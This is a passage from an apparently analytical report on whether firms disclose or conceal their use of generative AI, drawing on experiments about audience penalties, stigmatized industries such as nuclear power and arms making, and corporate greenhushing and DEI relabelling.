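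Raj and colleagues spent much of the project trying to change this penalty. They varied whether the story was in the first or third person and whether its characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. They also gave participants articles about AI's emotional abilities and gave the AI a name and a gender. Occasionally one of these changes seemed to work, but none did so reliably. In one experiment, making the AI seem more human increased the penalty, but two attempts to repeat that result failed.

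In the final experiment, the researchers used stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, and told participants that the author was a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. Both labels that mentioned AI reduced the stories' appeal, by almost the same amount. Readers seem to have objected to any AI involvement, whereas Kickstarter's backers cared a lot about how much of the work AI had done. Raj and colleagues think the label makes writing seem less authentic, and in every experiment where they measured perceived authenticity, it accounted for the lower ratings.

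Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of work labelled human. The study used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles. It measured how often people preferred a text, while Raj and colleagues measured how highly people rated it, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

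Some studies find no penalty, or even a benefit. Wang and Liang's literature review cites research on short videos in which disclosing AI use made viewers more willing to engage, particularly when they thought the AI was capable. It also cites a study of voice cloning in which people trusted an artificial voice more, and still did after learning it was artificial. Audiences punish known AI use in most of the settings researchers have tested, but a firm can't assume its own audience will.

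### What people rate and what they pay for

A 6% drop in ratings could mean a larger or smaller drop in sales. Kickstarter backers can choose among thousands of projects, so a slight preference for work without AI could shift a lot of money away from projects that use it. But a reader who thinks slightly less of a story may still want to finish it.

An experiment with 654 Americans in December 2024 tested this second possibility. Participants read part of a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated, rated it, and stated how much they would pay or work to read the rest. They rated the story lower when it carried the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more highly.

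Raj and colleagues ran a similar test in one experiment, offering participants another piece of writing if they gave up a ten-cent bonus. The AI label did not significantly change how many accepted. But in that experiment the label also did not significantly reduce the story's appeal unless the AI had a human persona, so this is weaker evidence that people's behaviour differs from what they say.

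Other behavioural results show the opposite. Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that customers bought less when a firm told them beforehand that they were dealing with a chatbot. Those chatbots were far more limited than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Kickstarter remains the best recent evidence of a loss of real money.

The difference may arise because someone who has begun a story can judge it directly, while a Kickstarter backer pays for something that doesn't exist yet and must guess whether the creator can deliver it. A disclosure that casts doubt on the creator's ability should therefore do more damage on Kickstarter. By this reasoning, the greeting-card publisher would lose less from customers who can see the finished card in a shop than from those who commission a design in advance.

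### When somebody else reveals it

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed AI use than when the user disclosed it. Two other experiments provide figures for this difference, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to hide its AI.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some participants saw a notice on each post that AI had generated or edited it. Others saw no notice, or a notice denying any AI use. A final group saw no notice but then read that, according to news reports, the agency had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

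The agency's notices disclosing AI use reduced the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and "edited by AI" did no less damage than "generated by AI". The notices reduced the agency's own trustworthiness by only 0.01 points, compared with 0.51 points when the press revealed the AI use later.

Long and colleagues also report that people who saw the notice retained 17% less information. But their statistical model shows only that the odds of answering a question correctly fell by about 17%, which is a smaller effect. Participants got 79% of the questions right on average, so this means about three more wrong answers per hundred. The notice had no significant effect on how many people clicked a link for more information.

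Participants did not suspect AI when the posts carried no notice, and an explicit denial did not significantly increase credibility compared with no notice. The posts were real ones from the agency's Instagram account and, as far as the researchers knew, were made without AI. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would notice AI-generated posts, and it does not establish that firms can hide their AI use.

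### Lying about AI

A firm can also deny using AI. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that said it did or did not use AI. In the scenario, they fell ill months later, received less cover than they had expected, and learned whether the company had used AI to calculate it. The table shows how likely they said they were to renew the policy, on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

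| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | 2.04 | 1.95 |
| It did not use AI | 2.22 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare each lie with the honest version of the same statement. The company that falsely denied using AI scored 1.11 points below the one that truthfully denied it. The scores of the companies that falsely and truthfully claimed to use AI did not differ significantly. They conclude that consumers judge false denial more harshly than false boasting. People's reported sense of betrayal followed the same pattern.

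A company that intends to keep using AI can either admit it or deny it. Most of the damage came from the AI use itself, and being caught denying it added little. Honest admission scored 2.04 and exposed denial 1.95, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap in general attitudes towards the company was larger, at 2.49 against 2.12, but still only about twice its margin of statistical error.

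This scenario probably makes AI look especially bad, because the AI had just calculated a disappointing payment for a sick person. Customers might mind an AI-drawn birthday card much less but still resent a lie about it. The exposure penalty would then be many times the disclosure penalty, as it was for trust in the health agency.

### The chance of discovery at which hiding stops paying

A firm that discloses AI use pays the disclosure penalty for certain, while one that hides it pays the exposure penalty only if somebody finds out. Leaving aside the cost of hiding, concealment is cheaper than disclosure when

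detection probability × exposure penalty < disclosure penalty.

Suppose disclosing AI use would cost a publisher 20% of its sales and being exposed would cost it 40%. Hiding would then lose fewer sales on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%, which is the disclosure penalty divided by the exposure penalty. In the model by Wu and colleagues, creators make the same comparison when deciding whether to hide or disclose.

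The two experiments on exposure give very different break-even points, even though both measured their outcomes on seven-point scales.

| Experiment and outcome | Disclosure penalty | Exposure penalty | Hiding pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency, trustworthiness | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Health agency, trustworthiness plus credibility of the posts | 0.19 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Insurer, attitude to the company | 0.90 | 1.27 | 71% |
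| Insurer, likelihood of renewal | 1.02 | 1.11 | 92% |

An agency that cares only about its reputation should almost always disclose its AI use. If it cares equally about whether people believe its posts, hiding AI use is worthwhile when the chance of discovery is below 37%. The insurer's customers punish disclosed AI use so severely that being caught hiding it would hardly make things worse, so the insurer would do better to hide it unless discovery was nearly certain. These figures are rough; the estimate of 0.01 in the first row, for example, is so imprecise that the true break-even point could be as high as a third.

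Opinion scales also don't measure the money at stake. Kickstarter may suspend a project if its creator fails to disclose AI use properly. Suppose suspension costs the creator all the money the project would have raised. If disclosure cuts the amount raised by 40%, hiding AI use is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 40%. With the 63% penalty from the matched sample, that threshold rises to 63%. Kickstarter can also bar creators who misrepresent their work from submitting other projects, which lowers both thresholds for creators who hope to use the site again.

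Firms have more reason to disclose AI use when audiences punish disclosure only lightly. Suppose a magazine would lose 6% of its readers if it labelled its AI stories, and 20% if it hid them and a journalist exposed them. Labelling would lose it fewer readers on average once the chance of exposure passed 30%. If hostility grew until labelling drove away 15% of readers, while exposure still drove away 20%, the chance of exposure would have to pass 75% before labelling was the better choice.

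Timing also favours hiding AI use. Disclosure reduces sales from the first day, while a firm exposed after three years keeps what it earned in the meantime. In the experiments, this delay lasts only a few minutes, and participants always learn the truth because the researchers tell them. The experiments therefore measure the harm exposure does to firms, but not how often firms are exposed.

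## What firms in stigmatized industries do

Experiments record how people react within minutes, but a firm may face hostility for decades, as arms makers, nuclear utilities, men's bathhouses and legal brothels have. Some gave up the activity people objected to, while others continued it but controlled who could see it.

### Stigma from an event and stigma from the business itself

Stigma is disapproval that attaches to a whole category of activity and spreads to whoever is linked with it. Sometimes it starts with an event. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Stigma* points out that BP's 2010 oil spill affected petrol stations half a world away. Core stigma, which the researcher Hudson described in 2008, comes from the business an organization is in, as with brothels, tobacco companies and gun shops.

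After a spill, an oil company can clean up, apologise and wait for people to forget, but people disapprove of a tobacco company's product itself, so it must either leave the business or live with the disapproval. *Whips, Chains and Books on Campus* (Coslor, Crawford and Brents) describes three ways of living with it. An organization can try to remove the stigma, as life insurers did by persuading people that a policy protected widows and children and was not a bet on somebody's death. It can make the stigma less visible to the audiences that matter, which is concealment. Or it can embrace the stigma, as promoters of mixed martial arts did by seeking out audiences who would enjoy the fights. Embracing the stigma is a form of open persistence, and it works only if such an audience exists.

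For most firms, AI use fits neither type of stigma exactly. If a greeting-card publisher prints an AI picture of a child with six fingers, the mockery is stigma from an event. If customers object to every AI picture, however good, they object to a category, but this isn't core stigma because the publisher's purpose is still to sell cards. Only a company that makes image generators would have core stigma.

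### Utilities that cancelled reactors

American nuclear power provides the most detailed evidence of restraint. Utilities never finished about half the reactors that regulators had approved. The usual explanations, such as the 1973 oil crisis and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, apply to the whole industry, so they don't explain why utilities completed 67 reactors in the 1980s but cancelled 39 others. Piazza and Perretti tried to explain the difference in *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (2015), which is also a chapter of Piazza's thesis, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016).

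The researchers studied 214 reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000, leaving out those that courts or state governments had stopped. To measure stigma, they classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral and calculated the negative share over the previous three years. They measured media exposure by the number of articles in the same period. They also calculated the fraction of each utility's generating units that was nuclear. The factors their model accounted for included the reactor's size and type, coal and oil prices, the Three Mile Island accident and the utility's experience.

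When coverage was more negative by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, a utility was about 13 percentage points more likely to cancel. The effect ranged from 5 to 20 points depending on the amount of coverage, and was weakest when coverage was heavy. Snoeren, in *When Too Much Is Too Much*, a summary for Bocconi University, describes the effect as reversing at high exposure. The model's coefficients imply this only when coverage is close to the heaviest in the data.

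Piazza attributes the weaker effect to habituation, since people stop reacting to a message they have heard many times. Another possible reason is that utilities had already abandoned their most doubtful projects by the time coverage was heaviest, after Three Mile Island. The remaining projects would have been harder to stop, whatever readers felt.

Utilities that relied more on nuclear power were less likely to cancel. On average, 13% of a utility's generating units were nuclear, and an increase of one standard deviation, or 16 percentage points, made cancellation about 13 points less likely. Piazza argues that this is because managers do not readily give up what they see as central to the company's identity. Snoeren writes that stigma had less effect on these utilities, but the model did not test this. It shows only that they cancelled less often at any given level of stigma.

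The study's main estimate depends largely on comparing years with one another, because every utility faced the same newspaper coverage in a given year. Interest rates and forecasts of electricity demand also changed from year to year, and the model included neither, which weakens the result. Piazza and Perretti did check construction costs, using estimates for 84 reactors. The cancelled reactors would have cost about 8% more on average, a difference that chance could explain. But utilities had cancelled only 10 of the 84, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

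Local protest is a more direct measure of hostility. A second study in the thesis, by Piazza and Dan Wang, covers 241 reactors. Utilities cancelled 73% of those with an anti-nuclear protest within 100 miles and 23% of those without one. Nearby accidents made almost no difference, with cancellation rates of 45% and 47%. The gap for protests may exist because activists chose projects that were already in trouble. When Piazza and Perretti held other factors constant, recent protests in the same state were associated with slightly fewer cancellations. The thesis also reports that cancellations led to further anti-nuclear protest in nearby communities, whereas activists tended to turn to other causes once a reactor was finished.

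Utilities showed almost all of this restraint by not starting new reactors. They rarely shut a running reactor unless it had reached the end of its life or had serious technical problems. If firms treat AI the same way, a backlash will stop more new uses than existing ones.

### Arms makers and their investors

Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that arms makers were more likely to sell their weapons businesses, and so leave the industry, after media attacks on them or their peers. Attacks on the firm itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on firms in the same branch of the industry, such as other missile makers, and then by attacks on firms in other branches.

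A firm that sells its arms business is cutting back, but the buyer can keep the factory running. Critics who wanted the firm to stop making weapons have succeeded, though the total number of weapons made may not fall.

Firms also have a financial reason to respond. *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma* (Sadri, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) found that criticism in the media between 1998 and 2016 could lower arms makers' stock market returns. The loss depended on who was criticising and for what. Politicians had the most authority when they condemned illegal behaviour, non-profit groups and the media when they condemned harm, and investors when they condemned unethical affiliations.

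Some investors, however, lose money if a criticised firm gives in. In 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed to stricter safety measures for its handguns. President Clinton hoped other manufacturers would follow, and Smith & Wesson's rivals feared the agreement would lead to more regulation. An investor who owned shares in several gun makers would have had reason to share that fear.

*How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries* (DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei, 2025) tests whether common owners, who hold shares in several firms in one industry, help firms to resist. It uses 2,827 articles criticising 151 arms makers between 2000 and 2016. After criticism, large shareholders in a firm's rivals bought more of the criticised firm. The estimated increase was 0.026% of its shares for each rival, worth about $2.55 million in a firm of average size.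 This is closer to the effect of nearly tripling the coverage, because the study measured articles on a logarithmic scale, although the paper describes it as the effect of one more article.

Nearly all the buying of stakes in arms firms came from index investors, who hold whole markets and cannot easily sell out of an industry. The buying was concentrated in firms that politicians had criticised. Over the next two years, firms in which common owners had increased their stakes did less to move out of the arms business, whether by selling military businesses or buying civilian ones.

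The link between criticism and resistance through share purchases is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. Index funds also buy shares automatically when savers give them more money, so their purchases may not be attempts to influence anyone. The study is stronger evidence that ownership and resistance are correlated than that investors bought shares to encourage resistance.

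A firm can also reduce criticism without leaving the industry. Vergne (2012) found that arms makers received less disapproval when they worked in several categories, because this diluted attention to the stigmatized one. Boeing, for instance, doesn't hide its military sales, which anyone can look up, but most people think of it as a maker of passenger jets.

### Bathhouses and brothels

A men's bathhouse, where men meet for sex, cannot sell off the part of the business that people object to. In *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole* (2009), Hudson and Okhuysen used observation, archives and interviews to study how bathhouses survive in places with different levels of hostility. They found that bathhouses tried to avoid attention and to keep the stigma from spreading to those who dealt with them, including customers, suppliers and even regulators. Their methods depended partly on how hostile the place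 was. According to Coslor and colleagues, bathhouses also presented themselves as promoters of safe sex, which drew attention away from the rest of the business.

Stigmatized businesses may keep operating even after a ban. MEL Magazine reports that bathhouses stayed open after cities banned them, and cites 1999 interviews with the owners of "sex clubs" in San Francisco. If those clubs were really bathhouses, their owners were concealing the business by renaming it.

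Nevada's legal brothels cannot hide completely, because they need customers and a licence. *Managing Image in a Core-Stigmatized Organization* (Wolfe and Blithe, 2015) describes how the brothels try to be visible while outsiders press them to stay hidden and some of the people involved want privacy. They invite outsiders in under controlled conditions, publicise their work for the community and stress what they have in common with ordinary businesses. Some helped sponsor a public camel race, according to the University of Nevada, Reno.

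The state still knows a good deal about the brothels. Sex workers must pass an FBI background check to get a licence, and they have regular medical tests. A brothel can therefore be discreet with its neighbours while being open with officials. Firms that use AI could do the same, for instance by answering a confidential government survey truthfully while telling customers nothing.

Hiding can also harm people other than the owners. The University of Nevada, Reno reports that some brothels do not let women leave for two or three weeks at a time, and that some women are not allowed in town after 5 p.m. Both owners and local rules impose such limits, so a hostile community can demand that a business hide rather than close.

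### When firms leave and when they hide

These studies suggest that four conditions affect whether a firm stops a stigmatized activity or hides it: how much of the firm's business the activity makes up, how visible it is, what stopping would cost, and whether partners would share the stigma. The table covers the first three for the four industries and for one use of AI.

| Activity | Share of the business | Visibility to outsiders | What leaving requires | Observed response |
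|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned reactor | Usually small | High | Cancelling the project and using other fuels | Utilities cancelled about half |
| Arms production | Varies | High | Selling the division | More sales after media attacks |
| Bathhouse | All of it | Partly under the owner's control | Closing | Avoiding attention and shielding partners |
| Legal brothel | All of it | High to officials, limited to the public | Closing | Controlling what the public sees |
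| AI drafts of product descriptions | Usually small | Low | Paying people to write them | Hard to observe |

A firm that does only a small share of its business in a stigmatized activity can leave more easily, because it can survive without the activity. But according to Vergne's finding, such a firm also attracts less disapproval, so it has less reason to leave. In the nuclear study, utilities with a small nuclear share still cancelled reactors more often. That may be because they could not hide a reactor, and a firm with an equally small activity that it could hide might keep it.

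Visibility probably matters most, because it determines whether a firm can hide what it is doing. A utility, for example, needs federal approval for a reactor and then spends years building it where neighbours can see it, so it can cancel the project or defend it but can't hide it.

Whether leaving is worthwhile depends partly on how long managers expect the hostility to last. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* (2025) describes how the stigma of American tobacco grew in three phases between 1980 and 2016, while the companies contested it. Stigma can also fade. Societe Generale's *Defence and ESG* describes a recent reversal among investors who used to reject arms makers. A firm that sold its arms division under pressure might have regretted it a few years later. When leaving is hard to undo and attitudes may change, a firm has a reason to wait, and keeping quiet makes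 waiting easier.

A supplier or other partner who fears the stigma may end the relationship, making it harder for the firm to stay in business, or may help keep the relationship secret. Secrecy is easier when everyone who knows would suffer from exposure. A bathhouse customer who wants privacy has good reason not to talk about other customers, but a dismissed illustrator has no such reason to keep quiet about a publisher's use of AI.

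None of the studies covered firms for which leaving and hiding were both easy. The utilities could not hide, and the bathhouses could leave only by closing. The four conditions come from comparing industries that also differ in size, law and ownership. Researchers who study how bathhouses survive learn less about owners who gave up, so their work may overstate how common concealment was.

### How well the comparison fits AI

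AI is easier to hide than a nuclear reactor because it is a method that firms in many industries use. A publisher, for example, can generate a picture without a building permit. The evidence from nuclear power is therefore more relevant to AI uses that audiences notice, such as a cloned voice in a television advertisement.

AI can also be harder to leave than a product line. A firm can sell an arms division, along with its staff and factory, but a publisher that stops drafting emails with a chatbot has nothing to sell. To give up AI completely, the publisher would have to change how dozens of employees work, check whether its suppliers use AI, and pay people for tasks that its rivals have automated. Giving up one use is much easier. The publisher could replace its image generator with an illustrator, then switch back if customers stopped caring.

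The share of a business that depends on AI is hard to calculate. A utility can count its nuclear units, but a publisher might use AI for every picture and almost none of its text. AI is then central to the business if the publisher counts pictures, but may be marginal if it counts working hours. The nuclear result therefore does not clearly predict what the company as a whole will do, although it does suggest that managers will defend the uses they consider essential.

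AI use is also easier to conceal than arms making. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute publishes a ranking of the largest arms makers, so critics know which firms to attack, and attacks on a named firm increased divestment the most. No comparable list exists of companies that write their advertisements with AI. A firm that keeps quiet about AI may therefore avoid the criticism that would otherwise have made it stop.

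Many firms that use AI resemble a bathhouse's suppliers more than the bathhouse, because they run an ordinary business with a connection that some customers would dislike. If AI companies behave like bathhouses, they will help clients keep that connection private. Coslor and colleagues mention an older and closer case, in which jazz record companies hid facts about how they made their records and kept selling them. The companies used pseudonyms to fill their catalogues with fictitious products that made them look more respectable.

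Cutting back on AI is also harder to prove than cutting back on nuclear power or weapons. When a utility cancels a reactor, anyone can see that the site is empty, and when an arms maker sells a division, the sale appears in the buyer's accounts. A publisher that stops using AI has no comparable proof, so it may pay for illustrators without winning back the customers it lost over AI.

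## Companies that went quiet about climate and diversity

Bathhouses and brothels keep quiet about something that many people condemn, but companies have also gone quiet about things that many people admire, such as cutting their emissions or recruiting a more diverse staff. Hushing means deliberately understating a practice, and it is called greenhushing when the practice concerns the environment. A company that hushes continues the practice but stops talking about it. Companies that abandon a practice usually stop talking about it too, so silence about climate or diversity, like silence about AI, doesn't show whether the practice has continued.

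### How attacks on boasting can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) observed in *Greenwash* that activists are often angrier with firms that claim to be green than with firms that make no such claim. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's environmental record while withholding the bad, and model how firms respond when activists punish greenwash.

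In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. Investors know how likely a good outcome is. The manager may or may not know the outcomes, and he can withhold what he knows but cannot lie. If he reports one success and leaves out the other activity, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that he withheld a failure, the firm faces a penalty, such as a boycott. The activist does not investigate a manager who reports nothing, because he has made no claim.

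The choice is difficult only for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success adds 1 to the firm's value, a failure adds nothing, and managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome. One firm has a good reputation, with an 80% chance of success in each activity, and another has a poor one, with a 30% chance. The table shows what each choice is worth to the firm after subtracting the expected penalty.

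| Reputation and expected penalty | Report both | Report only the success | Report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Good, penalty of 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Poor, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| Poor, penalty of 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, both firms greenwash. When there is a penalty, the firm with the poor reputation admits its failure, because investors already expect failures and it badly wants credit for its success. The firm with the good reputation stays silent. Investors already expect it to succeed, so it gains little from announcing a success and loses more by admitting a failure. Its silence is also easy to excuse because investors can't be sure the manager knows anything, which is the uncertainty Dye identified.

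That excuse weakens as firms keep better records. When the penalty is severe enough to end greenwashing, the firm in this example goes silent if its chance of success is above 67%. If managers learned the outcomes 90% of the time, only firms with a chance above 91% would go silent. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that push firms to adopt environmental management systems, which track a firm's impact. In their model, managers have no incentive to adopt one on their own.

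Some evidence fits the prediction for firms with poor reputations. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. However, Lyon and Maxwell model only what firms disclose, not which environmental projects they choose. Their model therefore explains how attacks could lead firms to disclose less, but it doesn't predict whether attacks would change what firms do.

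### Firms that kept quiet about a certificate

To study hushing directly, a researcher needs to know that a silent firm has something to announce. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, therefore followed companies that belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental certification. If a company didn't mention its membership, they knew it was withholding good news.

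Members were less likely to publicise their status when they faced a threat to their reputation that directly contradicted that status. An oil spill would presumably be such a threat, but a tax dispute would not. The effect was stronger for firms with better environmental reputations and when the audience understood and valued the certificate. Carlos and Lewis attribute this to fear of looking hypocritical. The well-regarded firm in Lyon and Maxwell's model similarly stays silent, but about a mixed set of results rather than a certificate.

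Carlos and Lewis warn activists that monitoring companies could stifle the practices it is meant to encourage. Their result supports only the narrower claim that scrutiny can discourage companies from publicizing what they do. A certificate is also an imperfect sign of good conduct, because a firm could keep its place in the index while doing less than before.

### The surveys that made greenhushing known

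Most press coverage of greenhushing draws on research by South Pole, a Swiss company that develops carbon projects, sells carbon credits and advises firms on climate strategy. *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022) reports South Pole's online survey of 1,220 organisations in 12 regions, nearly all with more than 1,000 employees. Every respondent made decisions about corporate social responsibility, so the sample leaned towards firms that cared about climate. Of the organisations surveyed, 23% had set a target to cut emissions in line with climate science (a "science-based target") but did not plan to publicise it.

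South Pole's press release, *Going green, then going dark* (2022), changed this figure to one in four of the companies *with* such targets. Since 72% of respondents said they had one, the survey's numbers imply nearly a third. According to the release, companies reported their own targets, and the silent ones were simply not promoting them. The Science Based Targets initiative, which validates such targets, requires companies to list them on its public website. A company with a validated target could therefore count as silent even though its target was public.

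South Pole's *Destination Zero* (2024) called greenhushing "the new normal". In its 2023 survey of 1,400 companies, 44% said that communicating about climate targets had become harder. Of those, 58% were communicating less as a result, which is about 26% of the whole sample. In its press release, *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024), South Pole instead applied the 58% to all companies that found communication as hard as before or harder, which would be about 39% of the sample.

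The report also states that 70% of listed companies admitted to greenhushing. Listed companies made up 64% of the sample, so 70% of them would be 45% of all respondents, which is more than either of the other totals. The 70% probably covers only listed companies that found communication harder. The news site Grist then reported that about 70% of sustainability-minded companies worldwide were deliberately hiding their climate goals, although the finding applied to only roughly a quarter of the report's sample.

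Other results in the same survey suggest that firms were not becoming quieter. The share that did not plan to publicise their science-based targets fell from 23% in 2022 to 18%, and 60% of American respondents were saying more about climate. Among firms that had cut back, 57% cited changing regulation or industry requirements, 45% scrutiny from customers and 43% a lack of data to support their claims, so hostility was not the main reason.

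South Pole's evidence that companies kept acting on climate is even weaker. In the 2023 survey, 76% of companies said they had increased their net zero budgets and 81% said they were on track to meet their targets. (Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing the rest from the air.) But 37% of the companies with a net zero target expected to reach it by 2024, which South Pole itself doubted. In the 2022 survey, 82% of oil and gas respondents claimed to have science-based targets, although the Science Based Targets initiative was refusing most companies in that industry. Companies that overstate their targets in a survey may also overstate their budgets.

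South Pole also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells carbon credits, which companies have often used to call themselves carbon neutral, so critics of those claims are in effect criticising its product. A survey suggesting that criticism frightens honest companies into silence suits its business. An outside research firm collected the data, but that doesn't correct the shifting denominators.

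### Claims withdrawn because they were weak

NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, examined the strategies of more than 70 companies from 2022 onwards and saw no sign of greenhushing. Companies were instead withdrawing carbon neutrality claims they could not support. Danone stopped making such claims for brands like Evian and published more specific pledges, including a 30% cut in methane from fresh milk by 2030. Volvo Group dropped neutrality claims for particular factories and set out measures to reduce emissions across its supply chain.

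In these cases, companies replaced misleading words with better ones. Lawsuits have forced some similar changes. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) describes a German ruling that Apple had misled customers by advertising a watch as "CO2 neutral", and settlements in which the meat companies Tyson and JBS agreed to tone down or remove net zero claims. Anyone who counts green claims would record all these changes as companies going quiet.

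NewClimate Institute has shown that some silence is an improvement, but not that greenhushing is rare. It defines greenhushing as a retreat from transparent and well-supported communication and looks for it in published strategies, so it would miss a company that never published its best work. Its sample also consists mainly of very large multinationals. The institute has a position to defend too, because it campaigns for stricter rules on climate claims.

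### Comparing what firms say with what they do

Settling the dispute requires measuring what companies say separately from what they do. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) sorts companies into four groups by both. "Vocal green" firms perform well and say so, "silent green" firms perform well but say little, "silent brown" firms perform poorly and say little, and greenwashers perform poorly but claim to do well. Researchers who measure only talk cannot tell a silent green firm from a silent brown one.

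Companies' public reports can be misleading about what they do. Lyon and Maxwell describe American electric utilities that joined a voluntary government programme and reported reducing their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003. Their actual emissions rose over that period, while those of utilities outside the programme fell. Participants could report successful projects and leave out their total emissions, so a reader of the programme's reports would have wrongly concluded that the participants had done better than the other utilities.

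Research in this area has also found evidence that some companies deliberately understate their environmental progress, which is sometimes called brownwashing. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Lyon explains that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental progress. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* cites evidence that firms whose investors favoured deregulation understated theirs.

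Hulbert (2026), in *Sounds of silence*, reports on "Value of Silence", a recent academic study by Sonam Singh and four colleagues. It found that up to a quarter of firms made substantive environmental improvements and chose not to disclose them. This evidence is closer to the question than an opinion survey, but a quarter is the upper limit. The estimate also depends on how researchers measure performance and decide whether a firm stayed silent on purpose.

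For 2025, the evidence that companies talked less is much stronger than the evidence that they kept acting. Trellis cites a Bloomberg count showing that large American companies' use of sustainability terms on earnings calls had fallen by 76% in three years. It also cites a survey of 75 firms by a Harvard researcher and a consultant, who found that 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. The pair concluded that hushing was widespread. But a firm that issues no new statement may still have its old one on its website, and the firms were again reporting their own actions.

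Individual cases are more convincing evidence of concealment. When a Trellis journalist asked to profile a large American company with a substantial fleet of electric vehicles, an employee refused, saying, "We don't want a target on our backs." The company was using the vehicles but kept quiet about them because it feared President Trump's dislike of them.

Public climate targets are poor evidence of whether companies are doing more or less. Russell (2025), in *TPI Ltd. Chair’s reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, notes that more companies had set long-term net zero targets than a year earlier, but that these targets did not match the emission cuts the companies reported. Some companies were still making promises that their conduct didn't support, even while companies talked less about climate on earnings calls.

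### Diversity under another name

American companies faced political attacks on climate policy and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. In ECGI's *Staying under the radar*, the accounting researcher Khrystyna Bochkay describes work with Thorsten Sellhorn and Katharina Weiß that traces the response in 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed companies file with the American securities regulator. From 2024, companies named opposition to ESG (environmental, social and governance) policies as a business risk, which they had hardly ever done before. In the same period they used "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" much less, and wrote more about "human capital management", "talent development" and "energy transition".

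Many of the underlying topics remained, so the researchers suggest that companies were camouflaging them, which this report would call renaming. American politics is a likely cause, because US companies also moved away from a well-known set of sustainability reporting standards after 2023, while use of the standards kept growing elsewhere. By 2025, however, American companies were also giving less detail and writing less about what they were doing. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish camouflage from a real retreat.

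The 10-K study is good evidence that companies dropped the "DEI" label. It is weak evidence about what happened to their diversity programmes, because it measures text rather than hiring, spending or the make-up of the workforce. A company that replaces "DEI" with "talent development" may have kept its mentoring scheme for women engineers or closed it.

### What carries over to AI

Climate and diversity policies have both supporters and opponents. The Wharton accounting professor Mirko Heinle told Knowledge at Wharton that firms can appear "not green enough or too green at the same time". A company that keeps quiet about these policies therefore avoids criticism from opponents but loses praise from supporters. A greeting-card publisher that hides its use of an image generator loses very little praise, because few customers would have bought a card for being made with AI. It therefore has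 more reason to hide than the owner of the electric vehicles did.

Exposure also has different consequences. If a journalist reveals the electric fleet, the company may have trouble with politicians but will please environmentally minded customers. The people who find out about the image generator, however, are largely those who object to it, and they learn of the secrecy at the same time. Greenhushing is therefore a poor guide to how often firms hide AI, because firms that hide AI probably gain more from secrecy and lose more if discovered. The exception is a company that wants investors, but not customers, to know about its AI.

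Lyon and Maxwell's mechanism does apply to AI. Suppose a publisher labels its AI pictures but not its AI-written verses. The label gives critics a reason to look into the rest of its work, and they have no such reason to look into a rival that labels nothing. If critics then treat the publisher as a hypocrite and ignore the rival, other publishers will learn to leave off the labels. The incentive to stay silent should be even stronger than in the model. There, a firm that admits everything escapes punishment, but a publisher that admits everything about its AI use still faces customers who dislike AI.

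Record-keeping matters for the same reason. A publisher that never asks its freelancers whether they use AI can truthfully say it doesn't know, and like the managers in the model, it has little reason to find out.

Climate researchers can compare what a company says about climate with its emissions, as they did with the electric utilities. No comparable public record exists of a publisher's use of image generators, so a fall in how often the publisher mentions AI is even harder to interpret.

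## Undisclosed AI use in newspapers, books and games

Newspapers, book publishers and game studios leave more evidence of their AI use than a greeting-card publisher does. Detection software can check published articles, staff at publishing houses have described their work to journalists, and game developers have answered surveys about their tools. Comparing this evidence with what firms disclose gives an estimate of how much AI use goes undisclosed. The estimate is much better for newspapers than for books or games.

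### An audit of American newspapers

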